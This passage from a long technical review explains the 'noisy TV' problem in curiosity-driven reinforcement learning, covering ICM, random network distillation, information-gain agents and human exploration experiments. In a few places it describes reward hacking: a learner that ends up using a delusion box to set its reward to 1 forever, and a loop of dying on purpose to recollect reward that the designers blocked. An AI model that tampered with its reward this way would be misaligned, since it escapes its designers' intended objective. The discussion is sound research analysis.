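In each case the forecast for the first toss is one half, so the expected surprise is 1 bit. For the fair coin there is only one candidate, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For the 90 per cent coin, each candidate has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The change in the agent's beliefs gives the same result. After heads, its belief in the heads-heavy coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) is about 0.53. For the fixed coin, the candidates have no entropy, so the gain is 1 bit.

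| Coin | Surprise, first toss | Information gain, first toss | Surprise, 100 tosses | Information gain, 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90% heads or 90% tails | 1 | 0.53 | About 48 | Almost 1 |
| Always the same unknown side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the first toss, neither the Shannon agent nor the Square agent has a preference between the coins. The Square agent's expected utility is −0.5 for each. But a Shannon agent that plans a hundred tosses ahead chooses the fair coin, which is the only one of the three that offers no information and the one the information-seeker ranks last.

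Aslanides and his co-authors define the information-seeker's utility slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Both definitions give the same utility on average, so they lead to the same plans, but they can give different values for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of something and an observation brings it down to 50 per cent. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1, a loss of 0.53 bits by this measure. The divergence measure gives a gain of 0.74 bits, which seems closer to what people mean by learning something.

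An information-seeker may still watch a noisy TV for a while, because at first it doesn't know that the images are random. The attraction can't last because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain. An agent rewarded for surprise, however, can keep getting reward from the noise indefinitely.

### Hooked on noise

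Aslanides turned these definitions into working programs for his master's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017). The programs move around a gridworld, a small map of square tiles. In the "Hooked on noise" demonstration, Aslanides placed a tile that emits uniformly random observations next to the starting position. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. The information-seeker ignored it and explored the grid normally.

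The programs only approximate the ideal agents. The software used by Aslanides and colleagues looks a limited number of steps ahead and samples possible futures instead of calculating all of them. It also can't list every possible map, since even a six-by-six grid with two types of tile has about 70 billion versions. The agents instead use a much smaller set of hypotheses, or a model that treats the tiles separately. The entropy-seekers failed even with these shortcuts, which suggests that the attraction to noise doesn't depend on perfect planning. But Aslanides and colleagues designed the grid to cause this failure, so the demonstration can't show how often an entropy-seeker would get stuck in an ordinary environment.

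### The alarm and the display

An agent can ignore noise and still explore badly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, preprint, October 2026) holds intrinsic rewards to a stricter standard. It compares two policies by whether someone with only one policy's record could imitate the record the other would have produced. The imitator may use random numbers and wait for a longer record, but must succeed in every possible world without knowing which one is real. If only one policy's record can be used to imitate the other's, that policy is strictly better.

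The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the first reading reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the agent doesn't get this information, but the display stays on and shows a digit and a colour. The agent chooses the digit by pressing a button, and a fair coin toss determines the colour. Display readings alternate with alarm readings, which the agent receives in both modes. In play mode, the display is like a noisy TV with a remote control, and the agent has nothing to learn from it because it knows from the start how the display works.

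An agent that inspects loses nothing by this standard, because anyone with its record can imitate the display by tossing coins. An agent that plays can't make up for the missing answer, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. An imitator would have to guess, and in at least one possible world the guess would be wrong at least half the time.

The Shannon agent chooses play. The first reading has four equally likely values in either mode, so it gives 2 bits of surprise whether or not it contains the answer. After that, every display reading gives the player another bit because its colour is random, while the inspector's dark display gives none. Viteri and colleagues assume that the agent gives the alarm a one-half chance of ever ringing and considers each further step of delay half as likely as the one before. The player then expects 0.81 bits of surprise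 from the first alarm reading and the inspector only 0.5, because the inspector already has part of the answer. The Shannon reward therefore increases with noise and with ignorance that the player could have avoided.

Every optimal policy for the Shannon or Square reward provably skips inspection, at every discount factor between 0 and 1. A more patient agent does no better, since looking further ahead only adds more coloured readings. A count-based bonus, which rewards rare observations more, also leads to play when the agent plans for at least 64 steps. So does a reward for empowerment, the degree to which the agent's actions can influence what it observes later. The empowerment agent plays because its buttons control the digit, whereas the Shannon agent plays for the colour.

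An agent that maximizes information gain chooses inspection at every discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, inspection is worth about 1.68 bits and play about 1.27. With a factor of 0.99, the values are 1.96 and 1.91. The gap shrinks because playing eventually yields nearly all of the information, and a higher discount factor reduces the value lost to delay. With no discounting, every policy is worth exactly 2 bits, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the alarm, so inspection is one of many optimal choices.

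This tie seems a minor flaw. After ten silent alarm readings, the player puts the chance that the alarm will ever ring at about 0.1 per cent, so an agent that trusts its initial beliefs has little reason to regret skipping inspection. The two policies differ only when judged by whether they succeed in every world, including very improbable ones. The tie also requires infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, undiscounted information gain always gives a strictly better policy a higher score.

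A more serious problem affects two other rewards for changes in belief. In a separate example, four fair coin tosses have determined four hidden bits. One action reveals all four at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Information gain favours the full answer, which is worth 4 bits against at most 3. But suppose the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities, with rises and falls both counted as positive. Revealing everything at once raises the true combination from 1/16 to 1 and drops the other fifteen to 0, a total change of 1.875. Revealing a single bit rules out half of the remaining combinations and doubles the probability of the others, which is always a total change of 1. Three bits in sequence are therefore worth 3 without discounting, so the agent chooses them over learning all four.

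The slower route earns more reward because it raises some probabilities before lowering them. The probability of a false combination that survives the first two steps rises from 1/16 to 1/4 and then falls to 0, whereas the full answer would have taken it straight from 1/16 to 0. The Hellinger reward, which measures changes in the square roots of the probabilities, has the same defect, giving about 1.76 for the slower route and 1.5 for the full answer. Under both rewards, the agent prefers the slower route at any discount factor of at least 0.9. Under both, it also gets no reward for pure noise and chooses inspection in the alarm example, so a test with only a noisy TV would not reveal the defect.

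Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always ranks the strictly better policy higher, but prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. Their results about rewards apply to exactly optimal policies. A learning program might never find the policy that maximises its reward, so a trained agent could inspect the alarm despite a Shannon reward, or play despite a reward for information gain. They disclose that AI assistants contributed to the proofs and generated the machine-checkable versions. The values in the four-bit example are simple enough to check by hand.

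### Two separate temptations

The table compares the delusion box with the source of noise. "Informal argument" refers to Ring and Orseau's reasoning, and "inferred" marks a result that follows from the agent's definition but that none of these works proves.

| What the agent's utility depends on | Delusion box | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Uses it (informal argument) | Ignores it unless it brings reward (inferred) |
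| Goal defined on observations | Uses it (informal argument) | Ignores it unless random images could satisfy the goal (inferred) |
| Correct predictions | Uses it (informal argument) | Avoids it (inferred) |
| Improbable observations (Shannon, Square) | No constant use in deterministic worlds (informal argument for Square; inferred for Shannon) | Watches it (proof in the alarm example; simulation in *AIXIjs*) |
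| Information gain | No constant use (inferred) | Does not count it as information (proof by Orseau and colleagues) |
| Goal defined on the state of the world | Declines it (inferred) | Ignores it unless it helps with the goal (inferred) |

An agent that resists one temptation may still give in to the other. The entropy-seeker declines the box but watches the noise, although neither gives it any knowledge. It declines the box only because it can predict what its own program will do. If the program could draw random numbers, the entropy-seeker would have good reason to use the box to generate noise for itself. An information-seeker would still have no use for the box. This is also an inference, since the programs in Ring and Orseau's box are deterministic.

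A reward agent can fail in the opposite way, by escaping noise but choosing a false input. Cohen and colleagues describe a reinforcement learner called Inq that explores more often when it expects to gain more information. Its rate of exploration falls to zero as the available information runs out, so noise can't keep it exploring indefinitely. They prove that its reward approaches the highest possible in every computable environment, including random ones, provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may explore too little. If Inq's world contains a delusion box with a fixed menu of programs, one of which sets the reward to 1 forever, and nothing else there gives as much reward, the theorem implies that Inq will end up using the box. Its exploration makes this outcome more reliable.

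Information gain has its own weakness, because an agent that seeks it can discount a forged observation only if it considers the possibility of forgery. Omohundro's rational agent similarly needs a model of its own measuring devices. If no candidate environment contained a delusion box, the agent would treat the box's output as evidence about the world and receive information gain for adopting false beliefs. An ideal agent avoids this mistake because it considers every computable environment, including those with a box, but the neural networks that approximate information gain in practice consider far fewer.

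## Experiments that put a source of noise before curious agents and people

A proof about a perfect planner doesn't show whether a real program will find a source of noise and stay with it, because neural networks learn by trial and error and miss many opportunities that an ideal agent would take. From 2017 onwards, researchers tested curious agents built from neural networks by adding noise to the mazes they explored. A group in Switzerland later ran similar experiments with people.

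### White noise on the screen

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wanted to keep a curious agent from wasting time on leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would never lose interest in them, even though the leaves neither respond to the agent nor affect it. Pathak and colleagues argue that a curiosity bonus should ignore the leaves and respond to whatever the agent controls. They think it should also respond to things that can affect the agent but are outside its control, such as another driver's car that could hit it.

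Their intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, has three parts. An encoder condenses each observation into 288 numbers, its features. An inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model receives the current features and the action, and forecasts the next features. The bonus at each step is

*r* = (η/2) ‖φ̂ − φ‖²,

where φ stands for the features of the next observation, φ̂ for the forecast of them, and η sets the scale. This is a prediction-error bonus computed on features instead of pixels. Pathak and colleagues train the encoder and the two models together. The inverse model's mistakes have a weight of 0.8 in the training error, so the encoder has to keep whatever reveals the agent's action. The forward model's errors have a weight of 0.2, which discourages features that are hard to forecast. It is less clear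 that the features will include the car, since an agent can usually tell which way it steered without looking at other drivers.

Pathak and colleagues ran the noise test in VizDoom, a research platform built on the game *Doom*. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It received one point for finding a vest, and the episode ended when it did so or after 2,100 steps. The agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and white noise covered a fixed 40 per cent of every image. They compared ICM with a version that had no inverse model and predicted pixels, and ran each algorithm three times.

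In the quiet maze, both versions learned to find the vest from this starting point at about the same speed, while an agent without a bonus failed. With the noise, the pixel version did much worse. Pathak and colleagues report a perfect score for ICM in one place and success "most of the times" in another, so its exact success rate is uncertain. They also tried random numbers as the bonus, and no agent trained that way reached the vest, so random reward alone doesn't produce useful exploration.

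This experiment shows that noise interfered with the agent, but not that the agent was drawn to it. The noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so the agent couldn't see more of it by moving or acting differently. The noise could still have done harm in two ways. First, the fluctuating error on about 700 noisy pixels in each frame could have obscured the bonus for entering a new room. Second, the episode ended at the vest, so an agent that found it gave up all further bonus, the same trade-off as between the coin pixel and the exit. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

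### Noise that the agent triggers

When a television flickers by itself in a corner of the image, encoding the flicker does not help the inverse model predict the agent's action. It would also increase the forward model's error, so training favours leaving the flicker out.

A remote control that changes the channel to a random picture defeats this defence, because the inverse model has to infer the button press from the change of picture. A simple way to detect the change is to give different pictures different features. The forward model then has to predict the features of the next picture, which is impossible because the next picture is random. The error stays high, and the agent can produce it at any time by pressing the button. An encoder could in principle record only that the picture changed, which would be perfectly predictable from the action. The forward model's share of the training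 error favours such an encoding but doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it.

To test this case, Burda and colleagues designed their nine-room maze to produce a noise problem, which they had not noticed in any of their games. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. In the version with a television, it could also change the channel. The reward again combined the point for reaching the goal with a curiosity bonus. They compared the maze with and without the television for two kinds of features: features learned through an inverse model, as in ICM, and features computed by a fixed random network. Each learning curve averages three runs.

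The television drastically slowed learning, though with enough training agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* describes the outcome as an agent that switches channels forever, which goes further than Burda and colleagues' own account. An agent might escape if it stumbles on the goal often enough for the task reward to outweigh the bonus from the television.

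The maze without the television also lacked the extra action. A stricter control would have given the agent a button that always showed the same picture. An agent choosing at random among five actions would waste about a fifth of its steps on such a button, which seems too little to explain a drastic slowdown.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) measures exploration more directly, by counting the states an agent visits. The experiment used MiniGrid, a set of small worlds made of tiles. Whenever the agent chose the "done" action, random integers replaced about half of its next observation. One agent received a bonus for errors in predicting the raw observation. Without the noise, it visited more states than an agent with no bonus. When it could trigger the noise, the number of states it visited fell sharply.

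### Curious agents that fired at nothing

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* reports a similar trap that, unlike the noise in these experiments, nobody had added on purpose. Its agents explored randomly generated mazes in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional simulator whose standard set of nine actions includes firing a weapon. Agents with ICM learned to keep firing until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in a way their forward model failed to predict.

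The table gives averages over 30 runs. In the mazes with a goal, an agent never started in the same room as the goal and earned 10 points each time it reached the goal. In the mazes without a goal, the score measures how much of the maze the agent covered.

| Agent | Task reward, mazes with a goal | Coverage, no task reward | Coverage, no task reward and no firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 8.6 | 191 | 217 |
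| ICM | 11.2 | 72 | 87 |
| Episodic curiosity | 24.7 | 475 | 492 |

In the mazes with a goal, ICM did slightly better than no bonus, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. With no task reward, the ICM agent covered less than half as much of the maze as an agent given no incentive to explore. The ICM agent's coverage rose early in training and then declined.

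Taking the weapon away hardly helped. The researchers watched videos of the unarmed agents and suspected that they were getting stuck close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes most of the view. If so, agents can get trapped without randomness or a special action. The textures stay the same throughout an episode, so a better forward model could presumably learn to predict the changes in view that these agents failed to learn.

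### People near a random region

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy TV for people. They recruited 63 volunteers through the website of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and analysed the choices of 57, whose average age was 24. Each participant saw an image with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. Participants had to find any of three goal images, five times in all. They knew the goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not how the images were connected, and their instructions left open whether chance played a part.

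Of the 61 images, six formed a path to the goals, three were the goals, two were traps away from the path, and fifty formed a random region that contained no goal. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a randomly chosen image in this region. There, a participant could click either of two disks to see another random image, or a third disk, always in the same position, to return to the path. The researchers made sure that everyone entered the region at least once by having whichever disk a participant clicked first at the fourth image lead there.

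For each participant, the end of the path led to the same goal practically every time. The chance of reaching either of the other two was about one in a hundred million per attempt. The likely goal was worth 2 francs for 21 participants, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. Those who had found 2 francs had a good reason to search for more, whereas those who had found 4 francs had none.

After the first success, people who had found less money took longer to return to the goal and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. But some members of the 4-franc group still explored the random region. In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. A Bayesian test favoured the absence of a trend by a factor of 3.7. That is only moderate evidence, and the confidence interval for the correlation, from −0.20 to 0.37, is compatible with a mild decline.

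Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people, three of them from the 4-franc group, for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions, which the researchers considered a sign of inattention. If these people were in fact absorbed in the random images, the published results understate how much the images attracted the 4-franc group, which had the least reason to be attracted to them.

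### Why novelty fitted best

The researchers compared four learning algorithms as models of the participants. One had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it began with high expectations of finding money. The other three also received an intrinsic reward, one for surprise, one for information gain and one for novelty. Novelty is high when the agent has rarely seen an image, whatever came before it, whereas surprise depends on the previous image and the chosen disk.

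They fitted each algorithm to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty-seeking algorithm best described most people's behaviour, and the information-seeking one came second. Novelty-seeking predicted more than 40 per cent of individual choices in the first round and more than 60 per cent by the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

The formula for novelty explains why this attraction lasts. Leaving forgetting aside, the novelty of an image is

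−ln [(1 + *n*) / (1 + *K* + *N*)],

where *n* is the number of times the agent has seen the image, *K* is the number of images it knows and *N* is the total number of views. Suppose an agent that knows all 61 images has made 200 moves, half of them in the random region. It has seen each of the fifty random images about twice, and each of the six images on the path perhaps fifteen times. A random image then has a novelty of 4.5 and an image on the path 2.8. After another 200 moves divided the same way, the values are 4.5 and 2.7. The random images remain relatively rare because there are so many of them, so the agent keeps its preference even though it has seen them all.

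Information gain, by contrast, shrinks with repetition. After ten clicks on a disk, one more click changes the estimated probability of any outcome by at most about a tenth, and after a hundred clicks by at most about a hundredth. An information-seeker should therefore lose interest, but this could take a long time, because the region contains a hundred disks with random effects and trying each one ten times takes a thousand clicks. A person who noticed that the disks all work alike would need far fewer. Forgetting could also prolong the interest, because people would relearn what they had forgotten. However, the models allowed for forgetting, and novelty still fitted best.

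Hope of a better goal should also fade. In their supplement, Modirshanechi and colleagues use an approximate calculation to show that an agent driven only by this hope stays in the random region while the possible prize seems large enough, but gives up after searching long enough without success. The steady searching of the 2-franc group doesn't fit this pattern well, although four rounds may be too few to reveal a slow loss of hope.

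The reason surprise fitted worse is less obvious, because surprise doesn't fade either. Once an agent knows the odds, a jump to one of fifty equally likely images always has a surprise of ln 50, or about 3.9, while a familiar disk on the path produces almost none. But a beginner finds every disk unpredictable, so the contrast starts small and grows with experience. By this reasoning, a surprise-seeker should be drawn to the region more strongly in later rounds, which is not what the 2-franc group did.

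Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, simulated 500 agents of each kind to obtain predictions before they had the data. The 2-franc group's behaviour was consistent with the simulated novelty-seekers and not with the other two kinds. This makes the result more convincing than a fit alone, since each algorithm with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters. Even so, the researchers present their model as a summary of thousands of choices and don't claim that it describes what went on in people's minds.

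Other experiments suggest that what drives exploration depends on the task. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study by the same group, also found that novelty explained people's search for a reward better than surprise or uncertainty did, in a world without randomness. It suggests that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if the task were to draw the most accurate map. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let participants move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were learning faster, and both expected learning progress and novelty influenced where they went next. So people can respond to how much they are learning, even if that isn't their main guide when searching for money.

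### Whether anyone knew that the noise was worthless

The experiments with programs give good evidence that behaviour follows the bonus. In VizDoom, success under noise depended mainly on whether the bonus came from features or pixels. In MiniGrid, the same bonus encouraged exploration until the agent could trigger noise. But an agent can choose noise despite its worthlessness only if it can recognise that the noise is worthless. ICM's forward model produces a single forecast, with no estimate of how far the outcome could vary. When the forecast is wrong, the bonus is the same whether the situation is new or random. No part of the module represents the difference, so these experiments can't show an agent knowingly accepting a counterfeit.

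These experiments also can't show how often curious agents meet this problem, because the researchers decided how much noise to add and put it within easy reach. The firing agents are more informative here, as is the noise that later work found in an unmodified Atari game.

To test what the human participants had learned, Modirshanechi and colleagues afterwards gave them a sheet with some of the images and asked them to draw the connections. Thirty of the 57 reconstructed the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goals, so most people who wandered into the random region were probably not just lost. The sheet included one of the fifty random images, and 28 per cent of participants correctly linked it to the fourth image on the path. Half of those had never gone from the fourth image to that one, so they had apparently understood that the disk could lead to any image in the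 region.

This comes closer to a knowing choice than anything the programs did. But people in the 2-franc group could have understood how the region works and still reasonably thought that a better goal was hidden there. People in the 4-franc group had no such reason to explore it, but they lost only time by wandering, since their pay depended on the goals they found and not on how quickly they found them. Some may have liked seeing new pictures, in which case the pictures had value in themselves and the word "counterfeit" wouldn't apply. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this group to people who keep scrolling through social media for new videos although they have better things to do.

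### Removing the bonus and offering a better one

An agent drawn to noise may want the bonus itself, may want knowledge but have a faulty measure of it, or may want nothing and act from trained habit. Switching off the bonus after training would do little to show which of these is true of the agents described here. Their policies receive images and not the bonus, so once training has stopped they can't detect that the bonus has gone, and they would return to the television in all three cases. If training continued without the bonus, the policy would gradually change, again in all three cases.

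Pathak and colleagues ran experiments close to both versions for a different purpose. They trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward and then moved it to the third level. With its policy frozen, the agent travelled an average distance of 319. When they continued training it there with the curiosity bonus, the average fell to 97. The agent had reached an obstacle that it couldn't pass, and everything before the obstacle was already familiar. The bonus dropped almost to zero and the policy slowly got worse. They compare this loosely to boredom.

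On the second level, set at night, the results reversed. The frozen policy covered only 32, and further training raised this to 466. A frozen policy can therefore keep exploring without any bonus, but only where the surroundings look familiar enough. The experiment had no source of noise, and its results are consistent with habit but do not rule out the other interpretations.

A more informative test would need an agent that plans by forecasting the bonus from each possible action. After the agent has learned to stay at the television, the researchers would correct its forecasts so that it expects no bonus there, without letting it practise. If it leaves at once, its choice depended on the forecast, but if it goes back to the screen until further training changes its policy, it was acting from habit.

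The second step would test whether the agent wants the bonus or knowledge. The researchers would restore the original forecasts and give the agent a lever that replaces its bonus with one that leaves out randomness. The agent would first practise in rooms without noise, where both bonuses are about the same, so that it would not learn to favour or avoid the lever. In front of the television, pulling the lever would take away most of the agent's bonus but give it a more accurate measure of what it can learn. An agent that wants knowledge should pull the lever, and one that wants the bonus should not. The researchers would count only the first choice, because after that the change in reward would begin to train the agent.

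The test could be simpler with people. Researchers could tell participants after the first round that the random region contains no goal, check that they understand, and charge a small amount for every click. Anyone who still went there would no longer be searching for a better prize, and the amount they were willing to pay would measure how much they valued the new images.

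## Random network distillation: rewarding novelty instead of surprise

A forward model can't learn to predict a coin toss, so an agent rewarded for the model's errors can collect reward from the coin for ever. One remedy is to base the bonus on a prediction problem whose answers involve no chance. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a problem, and researchers still use its method, RND, as a baseline for new bonuses.

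### Copying a random network

RND adds two neural networks to the agent. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns an observation into a list of numbers, which have no meaning, but the same observation always produces the same list. The predictor network receives the same observation and learns to produce the same list. When the agent arrives at a new observation *o*, its bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

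*i* = ‖f̂(*o*) − f(*o*)‖²,

where f is the target network and f̂ the predictor. If the target gives (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor gives (0.5, 0.1), the bonus is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25. The program then trains the predictor on the observations the agent has collected, so that similar observations earn less next time.

Burda and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on unseen examples of that second digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased. A predictor that copied the target perfectly on every possible image would make the bonus useless. Such a predictor exists, since the target network is one, but ordinary training did not produce it in this test.

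Both the inputs and the bonus need to be normalised. A frozen network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, and if they are badly scaled, its output hardly varies from one image to the next. The program therefore subtracts the running mean from each pixel, divides by the running standard deviation and limits the result to between −5 and 5. The first estimates of the mean and standard deviation come from an agent acting at random. The program also divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, because raw errors differ greatly between games and between stages of training. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a post that accompanied the paper, such details determined whether an agent never left the first room of a game or could finish the level.

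### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong, and only the first makes the error a useful guide to exploration.

| Source of error | Example for a forward model | In RND |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar examples | A room the agent has just entered | Remains, as intended |
| A random answer | The next toss of a coin | Removed, because the target network always gives the same output for the same image |
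| Missing information or too simple a model | An enemy that is off the screen | Removed, because the image is all the target uses and the predictor is able to represent the target |
| Training that fails to find the best predictor | A network that stops improving too early | Remains |

On these grounds, OpenAI called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". The two-pixel screen with the coin pixel supports the claim. It has only two possible pictures, so once the predictor has learned the target's output for both, the bonus is zero whichever way the coin lands. A forward model's error would stay at 0.25.

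But RND achieves this by measuring how little the predictor has learned about an arbitrary network, which need not match how little the agent knows about its world. Burda and colleagues relate the predictor's error to uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) similarly interprets RND as a signal of local novelty from a single random network. It finds that replacing that network with a distribution of random networks makes exploration more reliable.

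### Montezuma's Revenge

The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids skulls and lasers in the 24 rooms of the first level. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The best earlier method that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state averaged about 3,700 points and found 15 rooms.

Burda and colleagues made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose, so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. They let the curiosity return continue after "game over", because otherwise an agent attempting a dangerous jump towards an unexplored room would have risked all its future novelty. They stopped the return from the game score at "game over", so that the agent couldn't benefit from collecting a reward near the start, dying on purpose and collecting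 it again.

For comparison, they trained an agent that differed only in its prediction problem. Its second network had to predict the random features of the next image from the current image and the action. The table gives average final scores.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
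| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game might repeat the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one, so nobody could predict whether a step near the boundary would take the agent across, and the forward model's error stayed high. An RND agent gets little bonus at the same boundary because it has already seen both rooms many times and the bonus doesn't depend on which one comes next. This example is more revealing than a television in a maze because the researchers had added the randomness for another purpose and did not expect it to become a trap.

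With no game score, RND agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. Larger experiments did better. Runs with 1,024 copies of the game in parallel averaged 10,070 points, and one run of a smaller, longer experiment visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, scoring 17,500 points. These scores are no longer the highest. Chovanec, in *challenging Montezuma’s Revenge*, lists 43,000 points for Go-Explore, a method from 2021, but notes that it makes special demands on the environment.

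RND did not solve the game's longer puzzles. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To reach the last room, the agent has to leave two easy doors closed and save keys for the last two doors. It rarely did so, because opening the easy doors gave an immediate reward and the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh it.

Once an RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are difficult to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The design of the return may also have contributed, since the curiosity reward continued after death.

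### Ten pictures or an endless supply

The target network always produces the same output for a given picture, but it does not affect which pictures the agent sees. The agent can therefore still receive a bonus for watching a television that keeps showing pictures the predictor has not learned.

Suppose that each viewing of a picture halves the predictor's distance from the target, and that learning one picture doesn't help with any other. Each viewing then divides the squared error, and so the bonus, by four. However often the agent sees a picture, the total bonus from it is at most 1 + ¼ + ¹⁄₁₆ + …, or 4/3 of the first bonus. For ten pictures, the total is at most about 13 first bonuses. After 100 random changes of channel, the average bonus has fallen below a thousandth of its starting value.

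A television that draws from 60,000 photographs repeats a picture only about eight times in the first 1,000 changes, so almost every picture earns the full bonus. A television that shows random pixels would in practice never repeat a screen, because the number of possible screens of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey has about 17,000 digits. Under the same assumption, its bonus would never fall.

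Training the predictor on many pictures also makes it better at matching the target on similar new ones, as the test with digits showed. The bonus from a television that keeps showing new pictures can therefore decline once the predictor has learned how the target responds to pictures of that kind. How long this takes depends on the networks and on how varied the pictures are.

Familiar pictures can also remain attractive if everything else is even more familiar. Viteri and colleagues analyse a related novelty bonus that gives 1/√(*n* + 1) for an observation the agent has seen *n* times. After watching a blank screen for 400 steps, the agent gets about 0.05 for seeing it again. If it has instead seen four pictures 100 times each, it gets about 0.1 for the next one. Both bonuses keep falling, but the one for the changing screen stays about twice as large. RND does not follow this formula,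 but its bonus also depends on how often the agent has seen something similar. An agent with nowhere new to go could therefore still prefer a television with a few channels to a wall.

### Measurements under noise

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* tested RND against endless supplies of this kind. In the MiniGrid rooms, RND explored well without the agent-triggered noise and poorly with it. Bad settings are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers tuned each method separately for both conditions. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they gave the agent a button that replaced the next image with a random photograph, and RND again did much worse. It also failed in *Super Mario Bros.* when the button produced random pixels. The paper suggests that RND's estimate of what is unfamiliar breaks down when the trap contains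 many new states.

Hou and colleagues used RND as a baseline in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. RND covered 45.5 per cent of them in the ordinary version and 28.0 per cent when an extra control could produce random observations, a relative fall of 38.5 per cent. The results varied widely over the five runs. The extra control also froze the car, so part of the fall may have come from wasted time rather than attraction to the noise. But coverage fell by only 12.4 per cent under the same conditions when the agent received a bonus for learning progress, so freezing does not necessarily cause a fall as large as RND's. Hou and colleagues also report that, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND needed 50 million steps to make the progress that their own method made within 20 million.

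RND's performance also depends on what its predictor receives. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares two versions of RND in a grid where some cells show random pixels and others show something an agent can learn. When RND receives the pixels, every visit to a random cell produces a new picture, and the agent fails in the same way as one rewarded for prediction error. The random pictures can't affect the bonus in the other version, where RND receives the agent's state instead. This version was the strongest baseline, but late in training its agent spent only 52.8 per cent of its time in the learnable region. This is expected if the bonus depends on where the agent is, because random and learnable cells then become familiar equally fast and the agent has no reason to prefer the learnable ones.

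### A predictor that generalises too well

A predictor that learned to treat all television pictures as familiar would solve the noise problem, but it could treat a new room as familiar too. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) analyses cases in which the error disappears even for unfamiliar inputs. This happens when the target network's output varies too smoothly, so a predictor trained on a few inputs also predicts the correct outputs for inputs between and around them. The paper proposes a target network that lets the designer set how sensitive it is to small differences between inputs.

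*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports an extreme case in which researchers used RND's error to warn of unfamiliar situations. The agent observed only 44 numbers from its own body sensors, and the predictor matched the target almost at once, so the error became nearly constant and gave no information about danger. A designer who makes RND more sensitive to avoid this collapse should expect it to respond more to noise as well. The right balance depends on how real discoveries differ from random pictures in a given environment. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a separate weakness, an inconsistent bonus, by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed.

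### Counting steps instead of comparing pictures

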